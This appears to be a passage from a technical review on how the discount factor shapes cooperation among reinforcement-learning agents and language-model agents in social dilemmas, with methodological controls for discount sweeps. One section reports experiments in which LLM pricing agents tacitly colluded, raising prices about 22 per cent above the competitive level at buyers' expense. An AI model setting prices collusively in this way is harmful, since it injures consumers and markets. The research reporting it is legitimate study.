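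At a γ of 0.6, cooperators formed small, fragmented clusters. At 0.9 the clusters were larger and better connected, but at 1.0 they stopped growing and defection became more persistent. Du and colleagues explain that when γ is close to 1, expectations about the distant future obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

This decline is more likely to come from the learning process, because the agents' incentives do not explain it. A higher γ can only increase the value of reputation. Cooperating instead of defecting leaves an agent's reputation two points higher until reputation reaches a limit. If reputation makes up 60 per cent of the reward, as in most of the paper's descriptions of this experiment, those two points add 0.012 to the reward each round. Their total discounted value is at most 0.03 at a γ of 0.6 and 0.12 at 0.9, while defecting against four cooperators immediately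 gains 0.019.

The result at γ = 1 is also poor evidence about very patient agents, because without discounting the value estimates can keep growing instead of settling. The paper's broader sweep is better evidence, because it also shows low cooperation when γ is very close to 1.

Zheng and colleagues found a different reversal when they let agents stay out of the public goods game for a fixed income of 1. At growth factors of 2.05 and 2.66, cooperation rose with γ. At three growth factors between 2.13 and 2.50, it peaked at an intermediate γ and then declined.

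They attribute the decline to uncertainty. In this range, agents switch between defecting and staying out, so their neighbours cannot easily predict their actions. Cooperating is only slightly better than staying out even in good conditions. With a growth factor of 2.11, for example, an agent earns 1.11 by contributing when all the other participants contribute, but only 0.41 with one other contributor and one defector. A high γ makes an agent's estimates depend more on later rounds, which are hard to predict. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the uncertainty separately from the growth factor.

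Other features of training can prevent cooperation even when agents are patient. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, 32 separate deep Q-learners with γ = 0.99 played randomly chosen neighbours. On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a lattice with one shared neural network. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, but dividing the agents into ten groups with separate neural networks reduced the problem.

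### From lattices to grid worlds

Cooperation is much easier to carry out on these lattices than in a grid-world game because it takes only one move. An untrained agent can cooperate as competently as a trained one, and agents regularly try both cooperation and defection through random exploration. Agents need skill to cooperate in Cleanup and to defect in Gathering, so in those games γ can also affect whether they learn the skill at all.

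Lattice agents also have an easier credit assignment problem. Most of them observe an exact count of cooperators, and their neighbours can respond in the next round. A grid-world agent may not see the other agents, whose responses may come many steps later.

The values of γ are not directly comparable either, because a lattice agent discounts once per round of play and a grid-world agent discounts at every time step. The usual grid-world γ of 0.99 compounds to 0.61 over an exchange of 50 steps, which is below the 0.7 at which cooperation was already negligible in Ku and colleagues' simulations. Matching their γ of 0.9 per round would require about 0.998 per step.

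## Language-model agents told how much the future counts

Agents on lattices and in grid worlds learned the value of cooperation by trial and error, with γ as a setting in the learning rule. In experiments with language models, the researcher instead writes the rules, payoffs and discount factor into a prompt, and the model writes out some reasoning and chooses a move. Rewards from the game do not change the model's parameters, so it can adapt only by using the record of earlier rounds included in later prompts.

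Telling a language-model agent the rules and the discount factor γ removes much of the credit assignment problem, since the model can infer from the rules that defecting will lower its later rewards. But the stated γ may have no effect on the model's choices, or may affect them through associations learned from texts on game theory.

### Gossip among strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Nine agents running the same model played a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit of reward so that a recipient gains 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never reciprocate directly. The recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done, and later donors could read it before deciding whether to help the agent it described. Each run had 36 rounds, one for each pair, and each agent was the donor in four of them, but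 the prompt described a game that continues indefinitely.

Agents alternated between the two roles. If one defection ends all later donations to the defector, the value of cooperating is

$$-1 + 5\gamma - \gamma^2 + 5\gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{5\gamma-1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is positive when γ is above 0.2. It is −0.51 at a γ of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and about 198 at 0.99. Theory therefore predicts defection at the lowest of these values and allows cooperation at the other two, though universal defection remains an equilibrium throughout. The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five random seeds.

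| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| **Chat models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

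o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode responded most strongly, and both switched between 0.1 and 0.5, as the theory allows. GPT-4o Mini donated almost every time, even when donating was a losing choice. The results for Gemini and Kimi varied so much between seeds that their small increases could be chance.

At a γ of 0.99, the two groups of models cooperated about equally, averaging 85 and 87 per cent. At 0.1, the reasoning models averaged 14 per cent and the chat models 50. The reasoning models were more sensitive to γ mainly because they stopped cooperating when it wasn't to their advantage.

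DeepSeek's written reasoning in thinking mode refers to γ directly. At a γ of 0.1, it put the loss from a damaged reputation below the 1 saved by defecting. At 0.5, it valued cooperating at about 2, which matches the formula above, and defecting at about −0.333. The second value is what an agent would get if it defected once, never received another donation, and still gave up 1 whenever it was the donor. That is correct for a single deviation, although an agent with a ruined reputation would do better to stop donating and get 0. Gemini Flash-Lite defected in one example even at a γ of 0.99, because its reasoning overlooked the gossip and found no way for others to retaliate.

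A high γ alone did not make the reasoning models cooperate. When Zhu and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 but removed gossip, all four models defected every time. These models also donated at most 2 per cent of the time when they could gossip but were told the game would last exactly 36 rounds. With the same fixed ending, GPT-4o Mini still donated 96 per cent of the time and Llama 54 per cent.

### Patient and short-sighted sellers

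*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stated discount factor also changed prices. The researchers told two agents running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to maximise discounted profit while setting prices in a simulated market, and ran each condition ten times.

| Stated discount factors | Average price | Increase over the competitive price |
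|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One 0.95, one 0 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both 0.95 | $1.80 | 22% |

As with the Q-learning sellers, patience helped the agents cooperate at the buyers' expense. In one run with a mixed pair, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller whose rival charges $1.65 earns the most in the current period by charging about $1.55. The rival's higher price could therefore explain most of the short-sighted seller's increase, without any concern for the future.

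### Chances of another round

Other researchers tell agents the chance that the game will continue rather than a discount factor. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the continuation probabilities were 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two are above the thresholds for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and the third is below both.

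Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and 2 per cent of its moves at these three settings. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most at the shortest horizon, with rates of 88, 87 and 96 per cent. Each setting had only one tournament, and strategies that scored well became more common between phases, so the rates partly reflect who the opponents were. Differences in opponents probably don't explain the gap between the models at the shortest horizon, because matches there lasted 1.3 rounds on average. About three quarters of the moves were therefore opening moves, which an agent made before it had seen its opponent play.

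Agents sometimes mentioned the horizon without acting on it. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, then justified cooperating as a way to build trust in case it continued. At the same setting, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 sampled explanations and almost always defected.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on people, this time with six language models as the players. Some prompts gave a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and others gave a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths under those probabilities. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

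| Expected rounds | People, told the probability | People, told the length | Models, told the probability | Models, told the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 33 | 16 |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| 4 | 38 | 21 | 38 | 24 |

People cooperated much more as the continuation probability rose, but the models' average cooperation rate barely changed. Individual models differed widely. At every probability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about two thirds of the time. The other four models together averaged 9, 20 and 14 per cent at the three probabilities.

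The first row compares two descriptions of the same game, one with no chance of a second round and one with exactly one round. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 responded to the wording as well as the incentives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time under the first description and 38 per cent of the time under the second. DeepSeek-V3 differed in the opposite direction, cooperating 3 per cent of the time under the first and 12 per cent under the second.

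### A known last round

Models also differ in how they play when a game is about to end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included ten-round dilemmas, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

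Gemini's behaviour shows that it used the end date but did not follow the backward reasoning that would rule out cooperation from the first round. Cooperating until near the end can be sensible against partners who are likely to do the same. When the prompt gives no end date, cooperation may not drop in the final rounds. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with a hidden length, and they kept cooperating at rates of 89 to 95 per cent through the last round.

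A stated horizon can have a very large effect on cooperation in these experiments, but the effect varies between models. Reasoning models also differ between studies. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Zheng, Zhou and Wang, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 5 per cent of the time at a continuation probability of 0.75. Their successors, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, usually donated in the donation game at a γ of 0.5. The donation game was more favourable to cooperation, with a threshold of 0.2, compared with 0.54 for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma also met other models that often defected.

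Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that six recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Repeating the game with an uncertain ending made cooperation possible, but cooperation deteriorated sharply when the co-players varied.

### Weighing the future or recognising the game

A model might cooperate at a high γ because it calculates that defecting would lose more reward later than it gains now. Or it might repeat a conclusion common in its training text, that patient players cooperate, when γ appears in the prompt. The two can overlap, since a student who correctly applies a textbook formula is also weighing the future. The important question is whether the model's choice depends on the consequences in the game it is playing.

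Results from the donation game give some support to the first explanation. DeepSeek's figures at a γ of 0.5 fit that game's payoffs and alternating roles, and the reasoning models stopped cooperating at a γ of 0.99 without gossip. A simple association between patience and cooperation would not produce either result.

However, the prompt gave the agents a lot of help. It described them as rational and "far-sighted", even at a γ of 0.1, and told them to check whether deviating once would increase their total payoff. Zhu and colleagues tested prompts without the explicit advice on finding equilibria only at a γ of 0.99. DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini still donated every time, but a model that merely associated patience with cooperation would have done the same. The results don't show what either model would do without the equilibrium advice at a γ of 0.1.

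Another limitation is that the main comparison by Keppo and colleagues used discount factors of 0 and 0.95, which a model can tell apart with only a rough idea of what "patient" implies. Keppo and colleagues point out that the training data include textbook accounts of competition, and say that their experiments do not identify how the agents reach their decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the chance that the game ends makes memorised answers less useful. That argument is weak for the broad pattern they found, because textbooks also contain the advice to defect when the future is short.

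The following tests would separate the explanations better.

| Test | If the model weighs consequences | If it associates patience with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep γ at 0.5 in the donation game, but cut the benefit from 5 to 1.5 | It stops donating, because the threshold is now 0.67 | It keeps donating |
| Compare γ = 0.15 with γ = 0.25 in the original game | It can switch from defecting to donating | It treats both as impatient and defects |
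| Use a game like Gathering, in which an attack has an early cost and a later reward | It attacks more at a high γ | It attacks less at a high γ |
| Describe the same discounting without the symbol or the word "discount" | Its choices stay the same | Its choices may change |

A model could pass the first two tests by applying a memorized formula for the donation game. The third is harder to pass from memory because the usual lesson about patience leads to the wrong answer. For the fourth, a researcher could use plain wording like the prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), which gives a 70 per cent chance of at least one more round. The earlier comparison between zero continuation and a single round was a test of this kind, and several models failed it.

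A model's written reasoning is not enough to show why it chose a move, because the calculation it writes may have little to do with the choice. Researchers could test this by changing a number in the calculation, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its move changes.

### The horizon a model brings with it

Passing all these tests would show that a model can adopt a horizon on request, but it would reveal little about the horizon the model acquired in training or would use if the prompt gave no γ. The γ in a prompt is part of the task description, like the payoffs. o4-mini's parameters were the same when it defected at 0.1 and when it donated at 0.99. The prompt's γ also need not be related to the one used in training, which for a model such as *Limite 1B* was set to 1 within a single answer.

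*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents without giving them a discount factor. Groups of four agents, running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, shared an energy reserve that regrows, and each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply going. In the scarcest condition, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the most that the reserve could replace in a round. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest, which reduced the agents' own later supply.

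The researchers calculated that self-interested players with a γ of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve. The actual depletion looked more like the result for players who valued later supply less, but this does not establish that the models had a short horizon. Their combined need in that condition was about 1.2 times the maximum regrowth, so they may have asked only for what they needed each night. They also could not communicate or see what the others had taken, so even an agent that cared about later rounds might have expected the others to drain the reserve.

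## What else changes when the discount factor changes

When Zhu and colleagues changed the discount factor (γ) in a language model's prompt, the model's parameters stayed the same. In an agent that learns from rewards, however, γ is part of the learning rule. Raising it gives later rewards more weight, but it also makes value estimates larger and noisier, slows learning, and changes how the end of an episode affects the agent. Any of these side effects can change how often agents cooperate, even in a game where patience gives them no reason to cooperate.

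### Larger values

A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at a γ of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The size of the values doesn't affect a Q-learner that only compares its estimates, as long as its starting estimates grow in proportion. Researchers often leave those starting estimates fixed.

The same starting estimate is less optimistic when γ is high, because steady cooperation is then worth more. Ku and colleagues, for example, started their lattice agents with random estimates between 0 and 1. In their game, steady mutual cooperation is worth 3.3 at a γ of 0.7 and 10 at 0.9, so a starting estimate of 0.8 is 24 per cent of that value at the lower γ and 8 per cent at the higher one. Optimistic estimates usually help Q-learners discover cooperation, so the less optimistic start at high γ probably worked against the increase in cooperation that Ku and colleagues found.

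Scale also affects agents that choose based on the difference between two estimates. Many agents divide this difference by a fixed number, the temperature, and choose the better action more reliably when the result is larger. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that both players follow grim trigger. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth (3γ−1)/(1−γ) more than defecting, which is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 17 when γ is 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the agent defects 27 per cent of the time when γ is 0.5 and almost never when γ is 0.9.

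Part of that change comes from a real difference in incentives. When all rewards are multiplied by 1−γ, so that a steady reward of 1 is always worth 1, defection rates become 38 and 15 per cent. But this correction also shrinks the immediate gain from defecting, from 0.5 to 0.1, so agents act more randomly where only that gain matters. No single rescaling is neutral, so a careful sweep would try several temperatures at each γ.

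### Noisier and slower learning

If rewards vary independently from step to step with variance σ², the full discounted return has variance σ²/(1−γ²). That is 5.3σ² at a γ of 0.9 and 50σ² at 0.99. The immediate gain from defecting stays the same size, so an agent that learns from full returns needs about ten times as many samples to detect that gain at 0.99 as at 0.9. Q-learning avoids much of this noise because each update uses only one observed reward, but some still enters through the estimate of the next state's value.

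Learning also takes longer when γ is higher. If an agent with learning rate α repeatedly receives the same reward in the same situation, each update multiplies the error in its value estimate by 1−α(1−γ). With α at 0.1, the error halves every 69 updates when γ is 0.9 and every 693 when γ is 0.99. If the reward is 1 and the estimate starts at 0, a thousand updates bring the estimate to its full value of 10 at the lower γ, but only to 63 out of 100 at the higher one.

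Slow learning can look like cooperation. Take a Q-learner without memory whose partner always cooperates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting is worth 2 more than cooperating at every γ. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating, with initial estimates of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and defects at random once in a hundred rounds, so it rarely updates its estimate for defecting. Based on average updates, that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating after roughly 2,800 rounds at a γ of 0.9 and 6,900 at 0.99.

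A researcher who stopped both runs after 5,000 rounds would find defection at 0.9 and cooperation at 0.99, and might conclude that patience caused the difference. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, a higher γ postponed the collapse of cooperation, which shows that such a delay can happen when both players learn.

### Partners that keep changing

An independent learner also has to adapt when its partners change their behaviour. Suppose a partner adopts a policy that lowers the agent's reward by 1 on every later step. The correct value of a situation *n* steps before the loss begins then falls by γⁿ/(1−γ).

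| Steps before the loss begins | Fall in value at γ = 0.9 | Fall in value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 61 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has to revise its estimates for situations 50 steps earlier by much more than the 1 or 2 points it might gain from a defection. It also revises them more slowly, so the partner may have changed again before the estimates catch up. This could explain why cooperation fell at the highest values of γ in some lattice simulations. But unstable estimates can also move agents out of mutual defection, so the effect need not favour defection.

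### When a lower discount factor improves the policy

Researchers sometimes lower γ on purpose, even when they want high long-term reward. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for temporal-difference learning, which moves a value estimate *V*(*s*) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the task calls for a discount factor of γₑ and the agent trains with a lower γ, its update is

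$$\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right] = \alpha'\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)-2\lambda V(s)\right],$$

where

$$\alpha'=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\,\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda=\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the update of an agent that keeps the higher discount factor but has larger rewards, a lower learning rate, and an extra term that pulls each estimate towards zero. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 raises the rewards by 10 per cent, lowers the learning rate by 9 per cent and sets λ to 0.05. The extra term is a form of regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting the noise in its data too closely.

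Amit and colleagues tested this in small random grid worlds, where the learner estimated the value of a fixed policy from limited data. They measured its errors at a γ of 0.99. Training with a lower γ reduced the errors when data were scarce, and it helped most when the data covered all states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. The extra term has no effect on states that the agent never visits. In a social dilemma, those might include the states in a long period of mutual cooperation.

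A lower γ can also help when an agent observes only part of its environment, according to Lefebvre and Durand's *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025). They split the loss from planning with a short horizon into bias, which would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, and variance, which comes from learning about the environment from limited data. A shorter horizon increases bias but can reduce variance.

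Lefebvre and Durand studied the effect of observation by generating 10,000 random environments with ten states each, then merging states so that the agent could no longer tell them apart. For each environment, they found the γ above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as more states were merged. When all ten states looked the same, an agent could set γ to 0 without losing anything. The same is true of learners without memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is their better move at any γ.

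They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with ten agents for each combination of γ (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 or 0.98) and observation noise (three levels). With accurate observations, the highest γ gave the most reward. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no γ worked.

Both studies used single agents, so neither shows what would happen in a social dilemma. But grid-world agents often see only part of the map and may have no memory, and a lower γ could make them more competent under those conditions. The effect on cooperation would depend on the game. In Wolfpack, cooperating is the harder policy to learn, so greater competence could help explain why short-sighted wolves shared more captures. In Gathering, greater competence would make attacks easier.

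### Training with discounting, scoring without it

Researchers usually train agents in social dilemmas on discounted reward but report undiscounted measures, such as the total number of apples collected in an episode. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives an example of how much the two can differ. An agent can stay where it is for a small reward *e* on every step, or walk for *H* steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 on every step. Staying has the higher discounted return when *e* > γ^*H*.

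With *e* at 0.01 and *H* at 100, staying gives the higher discounted return at any γ below about 0.955. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that stays collects an undiscounted reward of 10, while one that walks collects about 900. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 that scores 10 has therefore learned the best policy for its objective, but someone who saw only the score might think it had failed to learn.

Reporting each agent's return under its own γ helps to separate these cases. In a game with several learners, a researcher also needs to know the best return the agent could have achieved. The researcher can estimate this by freezing the partners' policies and calculating or training the best reply to them at the same γ. An agent whose return is close to that of the best reply has learned to pursue its objective, but if the gap is large, the agent's behaviour is poor evidence of what that γ rewards.

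Discounting during training can even improve the undiscounted score. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on six tasks and scored them by total undiscounted reward. They set the discount factor for the value estimates to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The best setting was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually reduced the score.

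Less noise only partly explains why shorter horizons worked better. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, which changes the horizon without scaling down the noise in the estimate of the next state's value. The best horizon was still usually shorter than the full episode. They concluded that values over long horizons can be harder for neural networks to represent. An agent with a high γ may therefore learn restraint poorly even when its objective favours it.

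In actor-critic methods, γ also has a narrower role in practice than in theory. Maximising the discounted return from the start of an episode requires weighting the policy update at step *t* by γᵗ, which is 0.007 at step 500 when γ is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues point out that most implementations omit this weight. Late decisions then affect training as strongly as early ones, and γ controls only how much later rewards count when each decision is evaluated.

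### The end of the episode

If an episode has a fixed length and no reward after the end counts, a high γ cannot extend the horizon past the last step. The table shows the discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode.

| γ | Value if the game never ended | Value at the first step | Average value over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
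| 0.999 | 1,000 | 632 | 368 |

An agent that cannot observe the remaining time has to give the same value estimate to situations that look the same but have different values. At γ = 0.9 this hardly matters, because only the last few steps differ much from the rest. At γ = 0.999, the value falls from 632 to 1 over the episode.

Pardo and colleagues compared agents that could observe the time with agents that could not on 19 simulated control tasks. At a γ of 0.99, the agents that could not observe the time often did as well as the others at first, then stopped improving. With no discounting, their performance often collapsed. In a sweep that ends near γ = 1, cooperation could therefore fall because the agents cannot observe the time.

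Counting the estimated value after the cut-off removes the conflict but changes what the agent maximises. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that this choice made a significant difference in simulated walking tasks and that researchers often don't document it. Two sweeps with the same values of γ may therefore train agents for different objectives.

### What a cooperation rate measures

Garrido-Merchán argues that three settings affect the cooperation rate in a repeated dilemma at least as much as the algorithm does: the agents' memory, their discount factor, and whether they share a source of random numbers for coordination. If an experiment found defection at a γ of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 in the standard game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, then on this argument it would have measured the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 rather than a property of the algorithm.

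The argument is sound about whether an equilibrium exists. When the discount factor is below 1/2, grim trigger is not a best reply to itself, whatever learning rule the agents use.

But being above the threshold doesn't explain why agents learned to cooperate, because mutual defection is stable at every γ, including 0.6. The incentive to cooperate is also very weak just above the threshold. At a γ of 0.51, cooperating is worth 6.12 and defecting 6.04, a difference that noisy estimates can easily hide.

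The learning algorithm also strongly affects the outcome. Random variation in learning made Barfuss and Meylahn's agents much more likely to reach win-stay, lose-shift, with the game, memory and γ unchanged. In Geng and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the expected time to leave mutual defection grows exponentially with the number of rounds in each learning batch, and the formula for that time does not include γ.

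Cooperation can also appear without an equilibrium to support it, as it did among the optimistic, memoryless learners that Geng and colleagues analysed. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, their formula implies that, regardless of γ, agents with 1 per cent exploration prefer to cooperate about 99 per cent of the time. With 50 per cent exploration, only mutual defection is stable, again regardless of γ.

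Garrido-Merchán also writes that a cooperation rate shows which of many equilibria the learning rule selected. This gives the algorithm a larger role than the comparison between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 suggests. The relative importance of γ depends on the values tested, because a change from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses the threshold in this game and a change from 0.9 to 0.95 does not. Researchers should report memory and γ in either case, but a threshold predicts only where cooperation could last.

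### Controls for a discount sweep

The problems above suggest the following controls.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test several values of γ on both sides of any predicted threshold | Mistaking a difference between two settings for a general trend |
| Vary the learning rate and the amount of exploration at each γ | Settings that happen to suit only one γ |
| Adjust the starting estimates to γ, or test several | Agents that begin more optimistic at one γ than at another |
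| Train for longer at a high γ, until behaviour settles | Temporary cooperation or unfinished learning |
| Use and report one rule for the end of an episode | Unintended changes in the objective |
| Report discounted and undiscounted returns, and compare agents with the best reply to their partners | Confusing a short-sighted objective with poor learning |
| Repeat the sweep in a version of the game where patience should make no difference | Effects of γ on learning alone |
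| Run many trials and report how they vary | Averages that hide a mixture of cooperation and defection |

Among the sweeps described so far, Meylahn and Schäfer's was one of the best controlled. They calculated a threshold for each game and varied the learning and exploration rates at each γ. They left out values of γ above 0.85 instead of extending the runs there, so their results don't cover the range grid-world studies normally use. Schaefer tested a wider range and compared optimistic with pessimistic starting estimates.

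The lattice studies used fewer of these controls. Zhao and colleagues compared values of γ at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, and learning rates at a fixed γ of 0.9. Ku and colleagues averaged their main results over 50 runs, but used a fixed range of starting estimates. Their runs lasted two million rounds, and estimates settle quickly at a γ of 0.7, so unfinished learning is unlikely to explain the lack of cooperation at that value.

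The problems with value scale, learning speed and episode ends don't apply to the language models in Zhu and colleagues' study, though five seeds per combination of model and γ is a small sample.

Changing the game instead of γ avoids some of these problems. When Hughes and colleagues delayed a penalty in Cleanup, the scale of the other rewards stayed the same. But a delay also makes temporal credit assignment harder, which introduces a different confound.

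The 2017 experiment by Leibo and colleagues included a condition close to one where patience should make no difference. When apples in Gathering were very abundant, removing a rival brought no benefit, and agents with a high γ did not learn to attack. If a high γ made agents more aggressive merely by changing how they learned, they should probably have become more aggressive in this condition too. This supports the incentive explanation for Gathering. Wolfpack had no such comparison, so the effect of the discount factor there could still come from the learning process.
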